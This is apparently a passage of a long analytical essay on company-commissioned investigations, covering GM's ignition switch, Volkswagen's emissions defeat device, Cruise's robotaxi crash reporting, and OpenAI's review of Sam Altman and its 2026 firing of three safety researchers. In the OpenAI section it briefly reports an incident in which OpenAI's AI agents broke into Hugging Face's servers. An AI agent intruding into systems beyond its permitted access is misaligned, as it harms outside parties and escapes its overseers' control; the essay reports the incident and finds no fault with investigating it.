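GM first linked the ignition switch to 13 deaths and 54 crashes. It hired Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, to pay people harmed by the defect. His office received 4,343 claims and rejected 91% of them, according to Fortune (2015). The fund paid $594.5 million for the rest, which covered 124 deaths and 275 injuries, CNNMoney (2015) reported. GM had acknowledged only 15 deaths when it settled with prosecutors, weeks after Feinberg finished reviewing the claims.

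Feinberg's total counts deaths for which his fund accepted a claim, not deaths that engineers traced to the switch. He ignored any negligence by the driver, and his office made no technical evaluations. Autoblog (2015) reported that 61% of the accepted claims involved another possible factor, such as drunkenness or an unworn seat belt, so the total probably includes some people who would have died anyway. It could also omit victims, since Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the fund excluded millions of cars GM had recalled later over similar ignition problems. The total shows that far more families had a plausible claim than GM's first count suggested, but not how many people died because of the switch.

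It also doesn't contradict the Valukas report, which left Feinberg and the courts to decide which accidents the switch had caused. Valukas's investigation could be right about why GM delayed the recall and still reveal little about how many people the delay harmed.

Feinberg was also an outsider whom GM had selected, but GM could not appeal his decisions and had set no limit on the total payout. He accepted claims for more than nine times as many deaths as GM had first reported, which suggests that a company's choice of decision-maker matters less once it gives up control of the result. GM also benefited from the payments, because claimants who accepted them gave up the right to sue.

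### Private interviews behind a public report

People suing GM wanted to see the evidence behind the report. GM agreed to disclose every company document the report cited, including privileged ones, but not the interview notes, summaries and memoranda. The interviews were not recorded or transcribed.

Furman ruled for GM in January 2015. He followed the reasoning in *KBR* and held that GM's business and public-relations motives did not defeat the privilege. Barra had promised to share the report, but not the conversations behind it, and GM had not used the report to support its case in court. As in *Upjohn*, the plaintiffs could question the same witnesses, and Furman ordered GM to name any interviewees the report had not named. That August, he largely granted GM's request to limit the plaintiffs' questioning of Valukas.

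The Justice Department learned somewhat more from Jenner & Block's lawyers, who told prosecutors orally what certain witnesses "might say". The lawyers framed this as hypothetical and handed over no notes.

Plaintiffs could therefore check the report against the emails it cited, but not against what engineers originally told the investigators. This matters most for the finding that senior managers did not know. Documents can prove that a manager received a warning, but a conclusion that nobody told her depends heavily on what she and her colleagues said in interviews.

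The ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm doesn't have to turn over notes in GM ignition switch cases* describes a later ruling about King & Spalding, another of GM's law firms. Furman found probable cause to believe that GM had committed a crime by failing to disclose the defect. He still ruled that the firm's internal files were privileged, because the plaintiffs had not shown that anyone created them to further a crime.

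### What critics did with the report

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the report "little more than an elaborate whitewash" on the day it was published (*CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, 2014). The group's three main objections are not equally strong.

The Center for Auto Safety argued that a stalling car is dangerous whether or not the airbags work, and that calling the fault an airbag defect reduced the number of people counted as victims and GM's liability. A federal court had told GM in 1976 that losing engine power on the road was a safety hazard. This undermines the engineers' excuse more than it undermines Valukas, who told the Senate that they had been wrong not to treat stalling as a safety issue. But the ruling makes it harder to believe that the confusion was innocent, and the group's follow-up letter to Valukas (Center for Auto Safety, 2014)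 accused him of leaving out material showing that top management considered stalling a safety defect.

It also said the report had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled models, which GM had reported to NHTSA. These claims were not established cases of switch failure, so their number doesn't measure how many people the defect hurt. Still, an investigation into missed warnings had good reason to examine them. The report said such routine reporting was not its focus.

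The report confirmed that two versions of the switch existed in 2001, one safer than the other. The best objection to the report was that it did not establish who chose the less safe one. Valukas's instructions help explain the omission. GM had asked him why the recall took so long, which he could answer without finding out why the company put a bad switch into its cars. But critics could identify the gap because the report had disclosed both designs.

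CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) used the Valukas report to show that a draft service bulletin said the cars could "stall" but the version sent to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005 did not. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about a Wisconsin state trooper who had linked the switch to the airbag failure in 2007, Valukas replied that GM had the trooper's report in its files, but nobody in its legal department had opened it between 2007 and 2014. A reviewer for the legal website Jotwell ranked the Valukas report among 2014's most interesting writing on lawyers' professional responsibility.

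GM still withheld much of the underlying record. Blumenthal asked whether it would publish all the documents it had given Valukas, and Millikin answered, "We will not." He said the dismissed employees could speak to regulators, but he would have to check whether their agreements let them speak to reporters. In General Motors' *GM Reaches Agreement with U.S Attorney's Office* (2015), Barra called the company's response "unprecedented in terms of candor, cooperation, transparency and compassion". The disclosure was unusually full for a corporate investigation, but GM and its regulator had decided how much to disclose.

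### Volkswagen's promise and its guilty plea

Volkswagen's engineers acted deliberately rather than through a misunderstanding. The company's diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised an official emissions test and made the exhaust cleaner during the test than on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

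Soon after the scandal broke in September 2015, Volkswagen hired the law firm Jones Day and the advisory firm Deloitte to find out who was responsible, as Carrier Management (2018) reported. Jones Day also represented Volkswagen in dealings with American law enforcement. The law firm interviewed more than 700 employees, according to the legal blog Dispute Resolution Germany.

Volkswagen at first promised to release the full report, but said in May 2017 that it would not, according to Gardner Business Media's *Court Blocks Use of VW Diesel Evidence Seized in Law Office Raid*. By then the company had produced a summary of Jones Day's findings, which became the statement of facts in its settlement with the Justice Department. The most likely reason for the change is that shareholders and car owners were suing for damages, and a detailed account of who knew what would have helped them.

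Volkswagen's settlement was much harsher than GM's. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, and prosecutors announced charges against six executives and employees. On 10 March it pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements (Justice Department, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*). Fortune (2017) reported that its general counsel told the judge the company was pleading guilty "because it is guilty on all three counts".

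On the central question of intent, the public got a clearer answer about Volkswagen than GM's published report had given about GM. Jones Day's investigation helped by supplying facts for the settlement. But an agreed statement of facts is written to support particular charges, and the defendant negotiates it with prosecutors. Without the report, outsiders could not see which of Jones Day's findings the statement omitted.

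### The raid on Jones Day

Five days after the guilty plea, Munich prosecutors searched Jones Day's office in the city. They were investigating suspected fraud over three-litre diesel engines made by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. They took paper files and a large amount of electronic data containing the results of the internal investigation. Volkswagen called the search "unacceptable in every way". In July 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court temporarily barred prosecutors from examining the material, as Just Auto reported.

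A year later the Federal Constitutional Court let them proceed. Its *Constitutional complaints relating to the search of a law firm* (2018) explains why. German law protected a lawyer's files from seizure only when the client was a suspect, or in a similar position, in the specific case under investigation. The Munich case concerned Audi, which had not hired Jones Day. Volkswagen had hired the firm but was not a suspect in that case, and a company does not gain this protection just because it fears a future investigation and commissions an inquiry. Prosecutors in Braunschweig were already investigating Volkswagen, but over separate offences. Jones Day could not bring its own complaint because it was an Ohio partnership without rights under the German constitution.

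The judges accepted that examining the files interfered with Volkswagen's right to control information about itself, but considered that the need for effective law enforcement justified this. They also warned that if every client's files were safe from seizure, companies could move evidence to their lawyers or choose which parts to hand over.

The German law firm Noerr, in *Confiscation of documents during internal investigations* (2018), called the decision "disappointingly formal". The objection has some force, because protection depended on which company in the group had signed the engagement letter and which prosecutor had opened the case. But Volkswagen had already used the findings to settle with one government when it asked a court to keep the files from another.

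### What Volkswagen's silence cost

The first disadvantage of withholding Volkswagen's report was delay. GM's report was public four months after the first recall and more than a year before the company settled with prosecutors, so senators could question Barra, Millikin and Valukas about it while the events were recent. Volkswagen's investigation began in September 2015, but its findings reached the public only in January 2017, through the settlement. German prosecutors had to wait until July 2018 to examine the files they had seized.

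Outsiders could not test Jones Day's investigation of Volkswagen either. Readers of the Valukas report know what he was asked to do, can see that he did not pursue the 2001 design decision, and can dispute his finding on senior managers. Volkswagen's critics could not tell whether Jones Day had left similar gaps or how it had judged the company's leaders.

Volkswagen had legitimate reasons for caution. Some employees faced criminal charges, and publishing accusations against others who had no chance to answer them could have been unfair. Those concerns would justify removing names, as NHTSA did with GM's report, or delaying some chapters until after the trials, but not withholding the whole report. Volkswagen had already pleaded guilty by May 2017, so secrecy could no longer help the company claim innocence, though it could still limit what shareholders and customers learned.

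The court's decision gave the files only to prosecutors. DW's *VW loses bid to block investigators* (2018) noted that the files' contents might become public in criminal proceedings. That would depend on whom prosecutors charged and which documents they needed to prove their case.

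## Cruise: a law firm and engineers examine a robotaxi crash

GM faced another safety scandal in 2023 through Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company of which it owned about 79%. One of Cruise's driverless cars dragged an injured woman along a street, and Cruise briefed several regulators without mentioning the dragging. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine those briefings and the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had dragged her. It filed both reports with a state regulator in January 2024, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

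Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and wrote that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge that included intent to obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

### Why the car moved again

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal. She walked across the lane of a Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The driver of a Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car, which had nobody on board, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

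Exponent reconstructed this sequence from the car's own recordings. After a collision, the software inferred the point of impact from the objects it had been tracking just before. The woman was so close to the bumper that the lidar (laser) sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Because of that error, the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane, its programmed response to a side impact, instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from treating the spot as a stopping place. The car halted only after its wheels began turning at different rates because the woman's body was resisting its motion. Otherwise it could have driven on for up to 100 feet.

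Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. It named the false side-impact reading as the root cause of the dragging and the map error as a contributing factor. It also noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### The video that was supposed to speak for itself

A Cruise engineer worked out from technical data that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and told colleagues on the company's internal chat at 3:45 a.m. Staff discussed it at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people. By then Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. Cruise planned to play it at that day's briefings, let "the video speak for itself" and answer whatever questions officials asked.

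The engineer played the video for an adviser to San Francisco's mayor, then tried to play it for the federal regulator, NHTSA. During the NHTSA call his home internet connection kept failing, and at one point he paused the video at the impact, took questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at either meeting. An hour after the NHTSA call began, he showed the video to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Several Cruise employees remembered the DMV seeing all of it at least once, despite more glitches. DMV officials said the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive.

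The video played properly that afternoon for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They watched it, asked to see it again, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the staff had not seen the full video before, and one recalled thinking, "what the hell, why is the car moving again".

Cruise also had to file a written report with NHTSA within a day, covering "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of that report and out of the update it filed about a week later. Its press staff were still telling journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian" hours after senior communications staff had learned that this was false.

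The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

### Two investigators and a gap between them

Quinn Emanuel investigated for three months and reported to the boards of Cruise and GM. It wrote that Cruise gave it unlimited access to employees and documents. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Jenner & Block, which had both investigated and defended GM over its ignition switches, represented Cruise before the state regulator.

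Cruise's regulator limited its choice about whether to publish the report. In December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to settle and said it expected to make its law firm's findings public. The commission's judge then ordered Cruise to attach the report to its settlement motion.

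The investigation was seriously limited because Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators. The firm heard only Cruise's witnesses on what the DMV had seen and on a phone call to the state commission. A Cruise employee said he had offered during that call to show the video, but the commission's analyst said in a sworn statement that he had not.

Cruise also lost witnesses by cutting 24% of its workforce in December. Quinn Emanuel learned only after the cuts that two remote operators in Arizona had been connected to the car that night. According to notes from an earlier internal investigation, one had seen the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and the other had seen the car already pulling over. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

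Quinn Emanuel wrote that, apart from a contractor's photographs and videos of the scene, it had no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging on the night of the crash. Koopman (2024) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that readers could easily misunderstand such statements, because the remote operators were contractors, not employees. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had no outside funding for his analysis.

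Neither investigator examined Cruise's wider approach to safety. Quinn Emanuel left the subject to people with engineering expertise, but Exponent's scope excluded Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology". So nobody had to explain why Cruise had built a car that, after hitting someone, would drive off without waiting for a remote operator. Quinn Emanuel recorded that staff asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. It did not assess whether that decision was safe.

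### What the engineers added

Cruise identified the root cause itself. It told NHTSA in early November that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, before Exponent issued its report dated 12 December. Exponent reviewed Cruise's analysis, inspected the car and met Cruise's engineers. It relied on Cruise's data and warned that it could not guarantee the data were accurate or complete.

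The investigation's more useful contribution was a detailed timeline that outsiders could examine. When Cruise released the reports, it said in a blog post that its car had "unavoidably struck" the woman. Exponent wrote more cautiously in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable". But Koopman found a calculation in the body of Exponent's report showing that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

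A rough check supports him. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second, and she was 21.5 feet ahead. If it could brake at 0.8 g, a hard stop on a dry road, its stopping distance was:

v² / 2a = 27² / (2 × 25.8) ≈ 14 feet

That left the system about 7 feet, or a quarter of a second, to react. The car sped up slightly and sent its first braking command about half a second later. Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but robotaxis are supposed to react faster than human drivers.

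Koopman also used the timeline to show that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

The redactions limited this kind of checking. Cruise said it had made them to protect confidential business information, but they covered even the direction the woman was moving when the Nissan hit her. Koopman assumed the hidden parts did not contradict the visible ones, but he still advised readers to treat both reports as the most favourable picture Cruise could present.

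### Bad judgment or an intent to deceive?

The best evidence for Quinn Emanuel's conclusion is that Cruise showed the full video to other officials, who could have told the DMV about the dragging. It sent the video to NHTSA at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour before filing the written report, and showed it to city officials that afternoon. This would have been foolish if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. Before the NHTSA call, staff chose the full video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball", and they drafted an answer about why the car had moved.

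Some of the silence may have come from a company habit of volunteering little rather than from a plan to deceive. Luu, who published a long digest of the report, thought the behaviour it condemned was normal in the technology industry and probably more transparent than that of most large technology companies.

The written report to NHTSA is harder to explain this way. According to notes from the preparation meeting, the deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly". After the call, another Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Both lawyers received the draft report that morning, and it did not mention the dragging. Koopman noted that the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved it. Quinn Emanuel put much of the blame on weak supervision of the paralegal who drafted and filed the report. But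 the paralegal said he had not known about the dragging, and at least one of the people who approved his draft did know about it.

Some employees said they thought the form was only about the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the form's request for "post-crash details".

Two interviewees said that an employee who attended the DMV briefing was relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel answered that such relief does not prove an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is right, but an employee who meant to disclose the dragging in the morning could have decided by the afternoon to say nothing more. On 10 October the DMV asked for video from nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it footage from six cameras, without the angles that showed the impact and the second movement most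 clearly. Cruise uploaded the original video that day, after officials objected.

Quinn Emanuel's wording about Cruise's intent towards regulators also varied. In some places it wrote that the evidence "does not establish" an intent to mislead them, which leaves the question open, but elsewhere it wrote that the evidence "shows" Cruise meant to disclose the facts to them. Cruise's leaders had, however, discussed the dragging and chosen not to correct the account they gave the press. One employee described them as leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

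### What the authorities concluded

The California case did not depend on intent. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. The California Public Utilities Commission's judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it took to give the commission the full details. Cruise raised its offer to $112,500, and in June 2024 the commission approved a settlement that also included new duties to report collisions (Claims Journal, 2024).

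San Francisco had opposed the original terms. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) argued that a settlement should not rest solely on facts from reports that Cruise had commissioned, and that the commission should develop its own account. The agency did not consider the reports accurate or complete, and it objected that Quinn Emanuel had treated Cruise's meeting with city officials as evidence of good faith.

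The consent order that NHTSA and Cruise signed in September 2024 largely matched Quinn Emanuel's criticism of the written reports. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its operations and safety for at least two years. NHTSA went further than the law firm and asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the two incomplete reports. Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add necessary details about the automated system's role. Those crashes were minor, and the gaps could have been either careless or deliberate. But the amendments show that Cruise had filed incomplete reports on other crashes too, which an investigation of a single crash was unlikely to reveal.

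The Justice Department was already investigating when Cruise released Quinn Emanuel's report, according to Fortune (2024). That investigation led to a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in November 2024 (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

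Prosecutors agreed with Quinn Emanuel about the morning video call, writing that employees had tried to show NHTSA the dragging but technical difficulties had stopped them. They based the charge on the written report Cruise filed that afternoon. Cruise's staff may therefore have meant to disclose the dragging on the call, and the company could still have filed a false report later. But Quinn Emanuel had applied its finding on intent to Cruise's dealings with regulators in general, and Cruise's admission contradicts that finding for the written report.

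The admission also has weaknesses as evidence. Cruise made it to avoid prosecution, and no court tested it. Cruise admitted an intent to "influence" an investigation, which is broader than an intent to deceive. In their announcement, prosecutors did not say which employees had that intent. But they had evidence the public lacked, because Cruise made witnesses available and shared some privileged documents under a limited waiver.

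They also gave Cruise credit for investigating thoroughly and publishing the findings. Quinn Emanuel's criticisms of its client held up well, but the finding most useful to Cruise did not, much like the finding of "no evidence of a deliberate cover-up" in GM's case. Most of the evidence against the Cruise finding was in Quinn Emanuel's own report, so readers could dispute it months before prosecutors announced the charge. But the report left many of its witnesses unnamed, including the employee who agreed with the DMV about the video, so readers could not judge how well placed he was to know.

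## OpenAI's inquiries into Sam Altman and into three safety researchers

OpenAI has twice investigated its own people and announced the outcome without publishing a full report. WilmerHale examined the board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023, and its inquiry ended with his return to the board. An investigation in 2026 led the company to dismiss three safety researchers. OpenAI's critics have had to work from short company statements, press reports and the accounts of people with a stake in the result, whereas Cruise's critics could dispute Quinn Emanuel's findings because they had much of its evidence.

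### The directors who chose WilmerHale

The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors pressed for his return, and four days later the company agreed to rehire him. All but one of the old directors left. Ronan Farrow, who investigated the episode for *The New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (April 2026) that the outgoing directors had demanded an outside investigation as a condition of leaving.

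Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, interviewed several law firms and picked Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Neither director had taken part in the dismissal, which is the usual test of independence. But both owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and Farrow described them as directors Altman had helped install. The review would help the board decide whether to endorse that settlement. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law at the time that the inquiry "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and staff.

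OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024, three months after hiring WilmerHale. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. It had examined the events around Altman's removal, the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and further issues it identified itself.

That scope sounds reasonably broad, but the company did not list the issues or publish the engagement letter. *An OA update*, a comment on an internet forum, alleged that the investigators examined only the firing and offered witnesses no confidentiality. The allegation is weak evidence because the commenter was repeating what someone else had said, but the published description is too general to refute it.

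### What "did not mandate removal" means

The board's special committee, which oversaw the review, released a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The committee wrote that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Some misconduct is so serious that directors would breach their duty by keeping the executive. In most cases, however, they are free to keep or dismiss him, and WilmerHale found that Altman's case was one of these. The finding is compatible with Altman having misled directors often enough to give them good reason to act, or having done little worse than lose their confidence. It also does not vindicate the old board, because directors can usually dismiss a chief executive over a clash of personalities.

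Journalists reported a stronger finding than this. Gerut (2024) wrote in Fortune, in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, that the review had found "that the board should not have fired Altman". The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) was similarly broad, but the article began more carefully, with the statement that the inquiry had cleared him of wrongdoing that would have mandated firing him.

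WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The statement had accused Altman of a lack of candour, so the firm accepted that this was the directors' real reason. But the directors could still have been wrong about Altman's candour. The committee did not disclose whether WilmerHale thought he had misled anyone, which was the main thing outsiders wanted to know.

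The committee added that the former directors had not dismissed Altman because they were worried about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This describes the directors' motives and is not a finding that OpenAI had no problems in those areas. The list also leaves out statements to the board, which were the subject of the accusation. If an executive gave directors false assurances about a safety test, the directors might well call the problem a loss of trust rather than a safety concern.

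WilmerHale's client was the new board, which had nothing to lose when the firm faulted the old board for acting in haste, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's answer. The firm also found that the departed directors had acted within their powers and given their real reasons. Those findings are more credible because they were less convenient for the new board.

Taylor was giving the board's own judgment when he said that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were "the right leaders for OpenAI." The committee did not attribute that opinion to WilmerHale, though the firm may have shared it.

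### Findings that nobody wrote down

In December 2023 it was unclear whether WilmerHale would produce a written report. Farrow said in 2026 that he and Marantz had confirmed it did not. He said the firm delivered its findings in oral briefings, and the only text to come out of the inquiry was OpenAI's announcement of about 800 words. The announcement fits his account, since in it the committee wrote that WilmerHale had "briefed" it several times but did not mention a report. Interview notes, slides or drafts may still exist.

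It is harder to establish who heard the briefings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides the two directors overseeing the review had received one, and Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. Farrow also said some directors thought the briefing should have happened. OpenAI said in its announcement that the committee knew the findings when it expressed confidence in Altman, and that the full board followed the committee's recommendation, which the board could have done without hearing the findings itself.

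Oral briefings are common for legal reasons, so the lack of a written report does not prove that WilmerHale found something damaging. But it left later directors with no record of the findings to consult. Summers resigned in November 2025, after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Bloomberg Government's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). If Farrow's source is right, the board lost one of the few directors who had heard the conclusions first-hand.

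Farrow contrasted the review with the investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which published reports hundreds of pages long. He also pointed out that if OpenAI sold shares to the public, shareholders could demand documents under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. They might obtain minutes or notes, but a court could not order OpenAI to hand over a report of the review, because nobody wrote one.

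### What witnesses said under oath

A 2026 trial covered some of the same events in open court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, had sued Altman and Brockman, alleging that they betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Jurors heard from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left after Altman's return (Fortune, 2026). Former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

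The most specific testimony came from Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly replaced Altman. *Close and Friendly*, a personal blog post by ppb1701, quotes her video deposition. Altman had said that OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked Murati whether he had told the truth, she answered, "No." She also accused him of telling different people opposite things. Yet she had pressed the directors to explain his dismissal more fully, because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

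Her evidence doesn't directly contradict the committee's summary, since the directors may have treated the episode as a matter of trust or given it little weight. But the distinction between trust and safety offers little reassurance when one alleged falsehood can concern both. In a written report, WilmerHale would have had to say whether it examined the episode and whom it believed.

Musk's lawyer told Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In a fuller response to Farrow, Altman had attributed the behaviour to a wish to please people and avoid conflict, and acknowledged that it had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career.

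Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow had found no "smoking gun" behind the dismissal, but many smaller episodes that together persuaded some colleagues that Altman could not be trusted with the technology. This may best explain WilmerHale's wording. A lawyer could decide that no single episode compelled the board to act and still accept that all of them together gave it a reason to.

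Witnesses also testified that the directors had followed bad advice from the board's lawyers, an issue missing from the committee's summary. But experts interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

OpenAI won the case on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors. The testimony about 2023 remains contested, and it came from interested people, since the former directors were defending their decision and Altman his job. But they testified under oath and lawyers could cross-examine them, whereas outsiders could not cross-examine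 WilmerHale's witnesses.

### Three dismissals and two explanations

The 2026 investigation concerned Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

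The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied the next day in a post, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

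OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not disclose what they were. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports OpenAI's account alongside the explanations the researchers say they received.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

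Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished removing it.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

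In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied being the source for an article in The Information about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They said they had followed the working norms of the time. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end a career, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access.

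### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree less about some facts than their statements suggest. Korbak could have broken a rule on confidential information while doing the safety work OpenAI had assigned him. OpenAI could then truthfully attribute his dismissal to information handling, while he truthfully attributed it to his contact with METR. Resolving the dispute would require knowing whether the rule was clear, whether his managers knew what he was sharing, and whether OpenAI punished other people who did the same.

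What matters most is how OpenAI treated similar conduct outside the safety team, because a company that wants to remove a critic can often find a genuine breach, especially where staff exchange sensitive material every day. OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger if it had disciplined other staff for such conduct, but the breach would look like a pretext if it had tolerated the conduct until these three researchers became inconvenient.

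Korbak's case depends on his messages to METR, the agreement governing what METR could see, and any instructions he received. In Wang's case, the request to the IT department would show whether she tried to give up the access, and the mailbox's log would show whether she used it afterwards. Balesni's case requires comparing the original documents with the versions he shared. OpenAI should hold nearly all of this evidence, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any. The researchers' accounts are specific enough to test, which counts slightly in their favour, but nobody outside the company has been able to test them.

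OpenAI also did not say, in the statements that journalists quoted, who had conducted the "thorough investigation". If its own staff did, the investigation's independence would depend on whether they reported to anyone involved in the dispute. OpenAI may have sound reasons for silence, including its former employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. But privacy does not explain withholding written reasons from the employees themselves, as Korbak says OpenAI did in his case.

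*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But an employer has no comparable duty to explain a dismissal, even when the employee worked on such an incident.

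### How fear changes what investigators hear

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the dismissals as evidence against letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so has a side in the debate, but the concern holds even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because staff who can't tell which conversations are safe will say less.

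A small calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of the effect. Suppose two employees know that a manager ignored a warning, and each has a 50% chance of telling an investigator. If they decide independently, the chance that the investigator hears about it is:

1 − 0.5² = 75%

Now suppose fear cuts each employee's chance of speaking to 5%:

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

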